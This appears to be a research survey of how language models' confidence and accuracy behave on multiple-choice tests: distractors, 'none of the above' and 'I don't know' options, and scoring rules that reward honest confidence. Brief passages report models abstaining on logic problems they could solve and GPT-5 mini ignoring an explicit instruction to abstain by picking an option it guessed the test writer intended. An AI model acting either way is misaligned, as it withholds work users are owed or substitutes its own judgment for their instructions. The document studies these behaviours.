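GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on LSAT-AR than on SciQ, but its confidence was only 6 points lower. It was more confident on the LSAT-AR logic puzzles than on the reading questions. The same puzzles were easy for the reasoning model o3, which was underconfident by 15 points, so a test's difficulty depends on the model as well as the questions. Underconfidence on easy tests isn't inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same accuracy as o3 on LSAT-AR with an average confidence of 98%.

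These sets differ in subject, length and number of options, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore created LifeEval, in which the model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a given margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the true probability. With a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

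Overconfidence rose by an average of 7.3 points in chat models and 1.7 points in reasoning models for every ten-point fall in the best achievable probability. Some reasoning models seemed to remember the life tables, but the effect remained after the researchers excluded answers that suggested this. LifeEval has no answer options, so the hard–easy effect can occur without distractors. On a multiple-choice test, distractors help determine difficulty, and the test writer can change them without changing the question.

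### Did researchers choose tricky questions?

Psychologists have long debated whether such results reflect the test taker or the test. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed in 1991 that people answer general-knowledge questions using cues that usually work. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league.

Suppose this cue gives the right answer for 80 of 100 possible pairs of cities, and the person reports 80% confidence each time. They are perfectly calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But if a test writer keeps all 20 pairs where the cue fails, because they make interesting questions, and only 40 of the pairs where it works, the person gets 40 of 60 right, or 67%, and appears overconfident by 13 points.

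In their experiments, confidence was close to accuracy on randomly drawn pairs of cities but exceeded it on a selected set of general-knowledge questions. Juslin also argued in 1994 that experimenters' choice of questions had produced much of the overconfidence in earlier studies. In 2000, Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued that the hard–easy effect came largely from selection and statistical artifacts.

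Choosing questions at random didn't always remove overconfidence, though. In 1992, Griffin and Tversky asked people about randomly chosen pairs of American states and still found overconfidence, especially about which state had the higher high school graduation rate. In 1999, Klayman, Soll and colleagues found that overconfidence varied between subjects even when they sampled questions at random. The choice of questions explains some human overconfidence but probably not all of it.

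Michael and colleagues favor a related explanation for language models, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Such a signal stays closer to its average than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If this is right, the hard–easy effect should appear even on randomly selected questions, and the LifeEval results suggest that it does.

The debate about selection applies to benchmarks too, because their creators often look for questions that models get wrong. HellaSwag, for instance, uses machine-written wrong endings that had fooled other models. A fair comparison would use a random sample of the questions a model will face, but no one has a complete list of them. The average overconfidence of nine points across Michael and colleagues' six sets therefore depends on the choice of sets, and a collection with more logic puzzles would have produced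 a higher average.

### How the number of options matters

Adding distractors usually lowers accuracy, but by how much depends on what they are. MMLU-Pro can't isolate the effect of number, because it introduced harder questions along with the longer lists. *Rigel-Ladon* kept each question fixed and added options to it, using a small text-classification model called Laya. In most of its tests, accuracy followed a simple rule:

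odds of a right answer with *K* options = odds with two options / (*K* − 1)^*c*

The exponent *c* was between 0.68 and 0.88. With *c* = 0.8, a model that gets 95% right with two options gets 89% right with four and 77% with ten. The rule was off by 5 to 11 percentage points on long lists that mixed options from five kinds of questions.

Confidence didn't fall along with accuracy. With 12 options, Laya averaged 95% confidence and 74% accuracy, largely because its software used a temperature setting that sharpened the probabilities for long lists, when the best setting would have flattened them. A temperature that suits short lists may not suit long ones.

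Kissling and colleagues also varied the number of options for the same facts, though their models never saw the list of options. Accuracy and confidence both fell as options were added. In next-token prediction models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so overconfidence shrank. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B and a small version of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, accuracy fell faster at first and calibration got worse. For larger next-token models and fill-in models like BERT, calibration error stopped changing at around 15 to 20 options. A model's measured calibration may therefore differ between a four-option test and a 20-option test of the same facts.

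In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160, and accuracy fell on every task. The score of the right answer dropped sharply, while the combined score of the distractors stayed fairly stable. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt didn't have the same effect, so prompt length alone wasn't the cause. Models increasingly chose options near the start of the list, and often stuck with a distractor they already favored when the correct answer came late. Splitting the list into small groups, or combining answers from several orderings, raised accuracy by about 20 points at 160 options. Renormalization can't explain these losses, since it doesn't depend on where an option appears.

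Adding wrong options lowers models' accuracy less when they can work out the answer themselves. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared lists of 5 and 11 options. The difference in accuracy was significant for every model on bAbI, a set of short reasoning tasks, but not for GPT-4o or the Llama models on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

Even options written for other questions can make a test harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combined the options of several questions into one list. When three MMMU-Pro questions shared 30 options, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 51% to 41%. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark tested. The method used no new distractors, so it added no new cues from machine-written options.

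Exam researchers have found that many distractors written for people are ineffective. They usually call a distractor functional if at least about 5% of test takers choose it and weaker test takers choose it more often than stronger ones. Haladyna and Downing reported in 1993 that few questions on the tests they examined had more than two functional distractors. In a 2005 review of 80 years of studies, Rodriguez concluded that three options per question are usually enough.

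On a four-option question with only one functional distractor, anyone who can reject the other two wrong options has about a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A model that rejects those two but knows nothing more, and reports 25% confidence, will look underconfident by about 25 points. The number of functional distractors depends on who takes the test, so a count based on students may be wrong for language models.

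### Near-duplicates and traps

The study by Rajput and colleagues of the classification model Jev comes closest to a controlled experiment on plausibility and confidence. They added options ranging from off-topic labels to paraphrases of the wrong answer. These shifted the odds on individual questions, but overall accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before, and the ECE of 0.077 barely changed. An average can therefore look stable while confidence in particular answers rises or falls.

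The result applies to mild changes in a classifier. The researchers removed any similar option that might also have been correct, and the strongest wrong option was on the list from the start. Replacing that option with a weak one would probably change accuracy much more.

A paraphrase of a wrong option can even help a model choose the key. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to the key and 0.60 to a distractor. If a paraphrase takes half of the distractor's probability, the key becomes the most probable option, with 0.40 against 0.30 for each of the others. A model can also reason that two options with the same meaning must both be wrong, because only one option can be the key. A paraphrase of the key can make the model less likely to choose it, as in the "zero" and "does not change" example. The model may be justifiably certain of either wording, but the test will mark one of them wrong.

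The most damaging distractors are a model's own mistakes, which *DCR* (2024) calls strong distractors. *DCR* reports that models did better with two remaining options than with three, mainly because the shorter list was less likely to contain a strong distractor. If a test writer always included the model's wrong open-ended answer, such as Geoffrey Hinton in the award question from SimpleQA, the model could no longer tell that its first answer was wrong by seeing that it was missing from the list.

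Selecting questions for their tempting wrong options can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. On a benchmark made from the 100 questions it got wrong and 100 it got right, its accuracy would be 50% and it would look overconfident by 40 percentage points. Other models would be affected too, because language models often choose the same wrong option.

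The table summarizes the expected effects, using the model that always reports 75% confidence where there is a number to give.

| Distractors | Accuracy | Confidence | Measured calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises, to 90% in the example | Should rise | Underconfident by 15 points if confidence stays at 75% |
| Recognizable by style | Rises if the model uses the cue | May rise too | Can look good without knowledge of the subject |
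| Strong | Falls, to 55% in the example | Should fall | Overconfident by 20 points if confidence stays at 75% |
| Near-duplicate of a wrong option | Little change in Jev | Little change for the key in Jev, but a fall if the model treats the copy as a new rival | Little change in Jev |
| Near-duplicate of the key | Falls, because the test marks a right answer wrong | Divided between the two, or high for one | Overconfident if confidence stays high |
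| Adversarial, chosen because they fool the model | Falls, possibly below chance | Often stays high | Very overconfident, even if the model is calibrated on ordinary questions |

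## Do "none of the above" and "I don't know" options show what a model does not know?

An ordinary multiple-choice question doesn't let a model reject every option or decline to answer. Test writers can add "none of the above" or "I don't know", but the results are hard to interpret. Models avoid these options on some tests and overuse them on others, often for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

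### What each option should do

A "none of the above" option lets a model assign probability to unlisted answers. In the earlier example, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.30 and all unlisted answers together 0.40. If "none of the above" is on the list, the right answer should stay at 0.30 instead of rising to 0.50. The new option should get 0.40, which makes it the model's most probable choice.

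This assumes that the list gives no evidence about whether it contains the right answer, but most test writers include the right answer in the list. If "none of the above" is correct on 10% of a test's questions, a calibrated model should give it an average probability of 0.10. A model that has learned from real exams therefore has some reason to give the option a low probability.

A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital can be certain that "none of the above" is correct when the other options are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that wrongly believes the capital is Sydney would also be right to choose it if the other options were Melbourne, Perth and Adelaide. So a model that chooses "none of the above" isn't necessarily admitting ignorance, and it can be right without knowing the answer.

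A model that chooses "I don't know" makes no claim about the answer and never earns a point. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the model should always guess instead, however accurately it can identify its own limits.

### Models underuse "none of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU this was option D, so the new option was correct whenever D had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for D became much less well calibrated. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the option too rarely. Neither five nor 20 worked examples in the prompt solved the problem.

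The same model was well calibrated when it judged a single proposed answer as true or false, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It therefore seems to have had some of the information needed to reject every answer in a list, but it didn't use it to choose "none of the above".

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on two altered versions of MMLU questions. "None of the above" replaced the right answer in one version, making it the correct choice, and replaced a wrong answer in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

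| Model | Original question | "None of the above" correct | "None of the above" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 60.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

When "none of the above" was correct, the average score was only 10 points above random guessing, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it less often than a random guesser would have. All 28 models also lost accuracy when it replaced a wrong answer, so they weren't simply ignoring it. If they had never chosen it, they would have had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, and their scores should have stayed the same or risen.

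Some of the altered questions may have been unfair. Removing the answer "a fetus" from a biology question, for example, makes "an embryo" a defensible choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, but its judgments matched human ones on only 72% of a 200-question sample. People also find the format difficult. In one experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct.

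Accuracy fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics. This is probably because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it is not listed, whereas many ethics questions require it to compare the options.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 40 points, but the probability of its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average. The comparison is rough because the model reasoned before answering in the accuracy test but not in the confidence test.

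The wording of the option also mattered. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 32% right when the correct option was "None of the above", but only 13% when it was "Answer not found". The two phrases mean the same thing here, so the score depends partly on how familiar the phrase is to the model.

### Rejecting a list is easy when the options are absurd

Models choose "none of the above" more reliably when the wrong choices are implausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave the classification model Jev and similar models lists with no correct choice. They chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists made from random choices. When the lists contained a question's own wrong choices, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time on ECtHR, a set of human-rights cases. When "none of the above" was not offered,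 their average confidence on ECtHR and a third dataset was between 0.74 and 0.87, even though every choice was wrong.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) found a similar contrast with photographs of dogs. When the distractors came from unrelated subjects, two models chose "none of the above" almost every time it was correct. When the distractors described similar breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 4% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B 34%. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models answering questions about videos were almost as confident after the right answer was removed from the list, and usually gave "none of the above" a probability near zero.

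A model can eliminate absurd options without knowing the right answer, so a high score on questions with absurd options doesn't show that it will notice when the right answer is missing from a list of tempting ones.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also blurred the photographs and added "none of the above" while leaving the right answer on the list. InternVL chose "none of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, and Qwen chose it 5% to 10% of the time. The researchers considered InternVL's behavior appropriate, although its choice was literally wrong because one of the other options was correct. InternVL seems to have chosen it as a substitute for "I can't tell", so the same choice can reflect either a firm belief that the listed answers are wrong or uncertainty about which one is right.

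### Does training improve knowledge or change a preference?

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above", using pairs of right and wrong responses. The table compares this version with one trained only on ordinary questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that were not used to train either version.

| Test | Version | Ordinary training (% correct) | Training with "none of the above" (% correct) |
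|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original question | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| | Option correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| | Option wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA | Original question | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| | Option correct | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| | Option wrong | 39.0 | 30.0 |

On MMLU, the gain of 29 points when the option was correct is much larger than the loss of 9 points when it was wrong. This looks like better judgment, but a stronger preference for the option could produce the same pattern. Suppose training only multiplies the weight of "none of the above" by four:

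- On a question whose right answer is missing, the best distractor has a weight of 0.50 and the option rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The model now chooses it, correctly.
- On a question whose right answer is listed with a weight of 0.70, the option rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The model still chooses the right answer.
- On a question whose right answer is listed with a weight of only 0.35, the option rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The model now gets this question wrong.

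The model gains points on most of the questions whose answers are missing and loses points only on those it was unsure about, without learning anything. The GPQA results favor this explanation. The model's score on the original questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it knew little that could help it reject wrong answers. Yet it chose "none of the above" more than twice as often when that option was correct.

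Researchers could use AUROC to separate the two explanations. It measures how often the option gets a higher probability on a question whose answer is missing than on one whose answer is present. Multiplying the option's weight by the same number on every question doesn't change this ranking, so a higher AUROC would show that the model had become better at detecting missing answers.

### When an added option causes too much abstention

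True/false questions can produce the opposite failure, in which models answer "Unknown" to problems they can solve. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third answer lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, to 59.5%, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4 nano chose it for 69% of the problems, although it had previously solved 62% of them.

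The same option lowered accuracy on four-option questions by only 1.2 points. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4 nano chose "Unknown" on fewer than 6% of the questions in one four-option set, even though it got only half of them right. Relabeling "true", "false" and "unknown" as A, B and C also made little difference.

The difference in instructions is a better explanation. The true/false prompt asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, while the four-option prompt only added "Unknown" to the end of the list. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can also mean that the given facts don't settle the matter, which is a substantive answer rather than an admission of ignorance.

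Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Models chose these almost as often, differing by at most 6.2 points. The researchers concluded that models abstain because an extra option is present, whatever it is called. However, the instructions still mentioned undetermined conclusions, so the models could infer what the new word stood for. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

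When the researchers removed the option and asked again about the abandoned problems, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so this result implies that the models knew the answers to about 32% (2 × 0.66 − 1). Even 32% may be too high, because the researchers also used a new prompt in which they urged the models to pay more attention and told them that reasoning could settle the question.

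The original accuracy figures suggest that the models lost even less knowledge. If the extra option didn't affect the problems they still answered, all 19.8 lost points came from the 34.5% of problems on which they answered "Unknown". They would have got about 57% of those right before, only slightly better than chance. On the problems they still answered, their accuracy was 59.5 / 65.5 = 91%, compared with 79% on the full set. "Unknown" was never correct on this test, so the models chose it too often, but mostly on problems where they had been close to guessing.

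Two other results support this interpretation. Models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed longer proofs. They also chose it for 85% of a separate group of problems whose conclusions were undetermined, compared with 34.5% of the other problems.

When the models were asked to explain their abstentions, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a failure of introspection, but the models were also repeating the prompt's definition of the abstention option. The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models, because a partner company hosted the tested versions, which performed considerably differently.

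### Models still choose wrong options when told that none may be right

Models might fail to reject a list of wrong options because they treat every question as having a correct option, or because wrong answers carry no penalty. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tried to remove both reasons. They deleted the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told models to reply ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned four points, abstaining earned zero and a wrong answer lost one.

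A model that chose a wrong option might not have known the answer. Kim and Jung therefore also analyzed separately the questions that a model had answered correctly all three times when the right answer was listed. The last column shows how often models chose a wrong option on those questions.

| Model | Correct with the answer listed (%) | Wrong option chosen after its removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
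| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 45.5 |

Two of GPT-5 mini's responses show how this happens. It correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198, then chose 1.618 because it was the closest option. On a question about graphs, it correctly worked out the answer, 3, and noticed that 3 wasn't listed. It then chose 6, the answer to a related problem, because it assumed the test writer had intended that. Both times, the model found the correct answer but disregarded the instruction to abstain, though its approach might earn points on an exam with a misprint. Failing to reject a list of wrong options is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know its own limits.

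GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option about 13% of the time whether the penalty was half a point, one point or two. None of these penalties was severe, since even at two points a guess is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Changing the instruction had a larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if no choice was correct, but 32.5% when told to abstain if it was unsure. The second instruction may fail because a model that has just calculated the right answer is sure of it. Reasoning before answering also helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option 13.6% of the time with reasoning and 69.5% without it.

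Kim and Jung never offered ABSTAIN on a list that included the right answer, so their results don't show how often models abstain unnecessarily. A model that always replied ABSTAIN would have scored perfectly on the questions whose right answers had been removed.

### Does avoiding "I don't know" prove a lack of self-knowledge?

Small models seldom choose "I don't know", but adding that option can still reveal their uncertainty. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each question twice, adding "I don't know" at a random position the second time. On a sample of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, a Qwen model changed only two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" but changed 21 to a different option.

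The researchers therefore counted any change of answer as an abstention. Across all models and datasets, this cut the share of wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but it also withheld right answers on about 9% of questions. Simply offering "I don't know" cut wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Whether a model changed its answer was thus a better sign of doubt than whether it chose "I don't know". But inserting an option also moves some of the others to new letters, and small models are often strongly biased toward certain positions, which could also change their answers. A comparison with a meaningless fifth option would show whether "I don't know" itself had any effect.

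Questions with no real answer test these options more directly. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) discusses a medical benchmark by Griot and colleagues with questions about an invented organ, the Glianorex. The answer choices included both "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", but even the best model, GPT-4o, recognized its limits only 3.7% of the time. Griot and colleagues considered this a deficit in self-knowledge.

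Hills gave ChatGPT one of these questions, and it chose an ordinary option. When Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Hills argues that the model had the relevant self-knowledge but needed a prompt to use it. But the follow-up question implies a possible mistake, so a fair test would also use it after questions about real disorders and check whether the model expressed less doubt.

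### Which controls would make the choice informative?

A model's use of "none of the above" can look good or bad depending on whether researchers count the times it chose the option when the right answer was listed or the times it failed to choose it when the right answer was missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* measured both errors on questions about long passages, after removing the right answer from two in five of them. The table shows how often models chose a printed "none of these" option. The last column gives Park and colleagues' *d*′ for the two rates, where zero means no better than chance.

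| Model | Right answer missing (%) | Right answer present (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 | 18 | 2.18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88 | 27 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 27 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48 | 11 | 1.18 |

Qwen2.5-7B has a lower *d*′ than Qwen3-32B. It did better on questions where the right answer was missing, but it also rejected many more lists that contained the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on both kinds of question, so a stronger preference for "none of the above" can't explain its advantage.

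Printing "none" as an option also changed the results. When ordinary lists included the printed option, Qwen3-32B answered 52% of the questions whose right answers were missing. It answered 99% in the study's pooled format, which combines the options of several questions and permits "none" only in the instructions. The pooled lists were also longer, so the printed option may not account for the whole difference.

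When a model can answer "I don't know", the best evidence of self-knowledge is that it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the earlier model, which knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses among four options on the rest, declines 30 questions. If it declines at random, it will still be right on about 55% of the questions it answers. If it declines only questions it would have guessed on, it will be right on an average of 47.5 of the remaining 70, or 68%. The abstention rate is 30% in both cases, so that rate alone does not measure self-knowledge.

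A model could achieve the same gain by recognizing which questions are generally hard, so researchers also need to compare it with a similarly accurate model, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

A test of either option needs several versions of the same questions.

| Version | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Original list | Which questions the model gets right when it has to choose |
| Option added, right answer kept | Whether the model rejects lists or declines questions unnecessarily |
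| Right answer replaced by "none of the above" | Whether the model notices that the answer is missing |
| Meaningless option added | Whether any extra option has the same effect |
| No options | Whether the model can produce the answer that the list omits |

The instructions should define the added option and give the same scoring rule in every version that includes it. Researchers should also vary the option's wording and position, and use distractors that are tempting but clearly wrong. The version without options is especially useful for checking "none of the above" answers, because it can show which answer the model would give instead. If a question about Australia's capital lists neither Canberra nor Sydney, a model could correctly choose "none of the above" whether it would have answered Canberra or Sydney.

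## Which scoring rules make honest confidence pay on a multiple-choice test?

Most multiple-choice tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that maximizes its score never abstains.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could rate it below an answer that contained factual errors. Developers select models and training methods partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model guess less can appear to make the model worse.

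Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that gives far more wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA's open-ended questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

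### Formula scoring

*Formula scoring* subtracts 1/(*k* − 1) points for each wrong answer on a question with *k* options, or 1/3 of a point with four options. The expected score of a blind guess is then

1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

which is the same as for a blank. Someone who can eliminate one option has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly and earns 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 on average. Eliminating two options raises this to 1/3.

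Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. The probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, so the most probable option always has a probability of at least 25%. A test taker who maximizes the expected score therefore never gains by leaving a question blank. People still leave blanks under this rule, often because they dislike risk, and doing so affects their scores.

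van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, compared the results of 5,914 Dutch medical students on two kinds of test. One used formula scoring and let students mark a question as unknown, while the other adapted to each student's ability and had no such option. Among students with similar formula scores, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the adaptive test. They probably had partial knowledge that they hadn't risked using. The effect was about twice as strong in first-year students as in fifth-year students.

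Ravesloot and colleagues, in *The don't know option in progress testing* (2015), describe the choice between the two scoring methods as a choice between bias and random error. Formula scoring favors students willing to take risks, while counting right answers adds noise from lucky guesses. Some studies found that penalties improve reliability (how consistently a test measures differences between people), but *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (2017) reports higher reliability without them.

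### Choosing the penalty to match a confidence threshold

A larger penalty makes guessing worthwhile only at higher confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and a blank earns zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The break-even point equals a chosen threshold *t* when *L* / (1 + *L*) = *t*, which gives *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. Formula scoring on a four-option question is the same rule with *t* = 0.25.

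The table shows the expected score for answering under four rules. A blank earns zero under all of them.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Formula scoring, *L* = 1/3 | *t* = 0.5, *L* = 1 | *t* = 0.75, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guess) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 33% (one option eliminated) | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
| 50% (two options eliminated) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |
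| 80% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. Otherwise a model has no information about the penalty for a wrong answer, and no single model can be best for every possible penalty unless it is always right. Test writers can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving *t* points for abstaining, one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

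If a model follows the rule, its decision to answer shows only that its confidence is above the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, a model that is 76% confident and one that is 99% confident both answer.

### Elimination scoring

Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed a different method in 1956. Test takers cross out the options they consider wrong, earning one point for each distractor and losing three points if they cross out the key. If a test taker gives an option probability *p*, the expected gain from crossing it out is

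(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 3 = 1 − 4*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/4, so an honest test taker crosses out exactly those options.

Crossing out every option but one earns three points if the remaining option is right and loses one if it is wrong, both three times the formula score. Elimination scoring also lets people stop before narrowing the options to one. Someone who recognizes two distractors but can't choose between the other two options is certain to earn two points by crossing out the distractors. Guessing between the remaining options would lower their average score to one point.

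The method still records confidence coarsely. Beliefs of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% lead to the same response as beliefs of 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%, because in both cases only the last two options are below 25%.

*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared elimination scoring with negative marking (also called formula scoring) in real exams taken by 683 medical students. The study used a modified version of elimination scoring because the original tends to raise average grades. Students left fewer blanks, seemed to guess less and reported less stress with elimination. The method was unfamiliar, so the university provided a lecture, a web page and online practice. Only about 27% of students answered the questionnaire about stress, and the compared groups came from different years of the program,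 so the results are less secure than those of a randomized trial.

### Probability scoring

A test can collect more information by asking for a probability for every option. De Finetti described scoring methods for this in 1965, and Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, developed the general theory. They required a scoring method under which students maximize their expected score if and only if they report their actual beliefs. Statisticians now call such a rule *strictly proper*. A rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, though others may tie with it.

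One obvious rule, scoring a model by the probability it places on the correct option, rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model's beliefs across four options are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Reporting them honestly gives an expected score of 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, but reporting 100% for the favorite raises the expected score to 0.50.

The quadratic rule, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, fixes this:

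Score = 1 − sum over all options of (*r*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *r*ₖ is the probability reported for option *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the key and 0 for the distractors. Suppose the model's true belief in option *k* is *p*ₖ. The expected squared difference for that option is

*p*ₖ(*r*ₖ − 1)² + (1 − *p*ₖ)*r*ₖ² = *r*ₖ² − 2*p*ₖ*r*ₖ + *p*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² + *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero if *r*ₖ = *p*ₖ and positive otherwise. Summed over all options, the expected score is highest only when every reported probability equals the true belief, so the quadratic rule is strictly proper.

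In the example, the honest report scores an average of 0.365, while reporting 100% for the favorite scores 0 and reporting 25% for every option scores 0.25. A test taker who is certain of a distractor scores −1, compared with 0.25 for complete ignorance. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that misinformation also has a lower expected score than ignorance under six other combinations of response format and scoring method.

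The proof assumes that test takers care only about their expected score. A risk-averse student may move the probabilities closer together to avoid a large loss, and a student who needs a few more points to pass may exaggerate their confidence. Giving four probabilities for every question is also a lot of work. *On the learning benefits of confidence-weighted testing* (2016) used a simpler format, in which students chose a point on a triangle whose corners were the three options. The center scored zero, and a confident mistake lost ten points. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) compared several such methods and found that the results depended on the subject of the test and that no method was consistently best.

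### Do models respond to stated penalties?

A language model can easily give four probabilities, but it may not adjust its behavior to a scoring rule in its prompt. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models four-option questions along with the points for answering correctly, answering wrongly and refusing. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, the models refused 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs applied to a pure gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could work out from the payoffs that they should refuse, but often didn't refuse when they had a real question to answer.

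Splitting the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer improved scores when wrong answers were heavily penalized. With one point for a right answer and an eight-point penalty for a wrong one, GPT-4o's normalized score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. The average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still worse than the zero they would have scored by refusing every question.

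Newer models do better, but they still answer too often. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. But all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points.

The same study shows that stating a penalty can change which system scores higher on a benchmark. The researchers tested a simple safeguard that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers differ. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 when only accuracy counted, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of one point.

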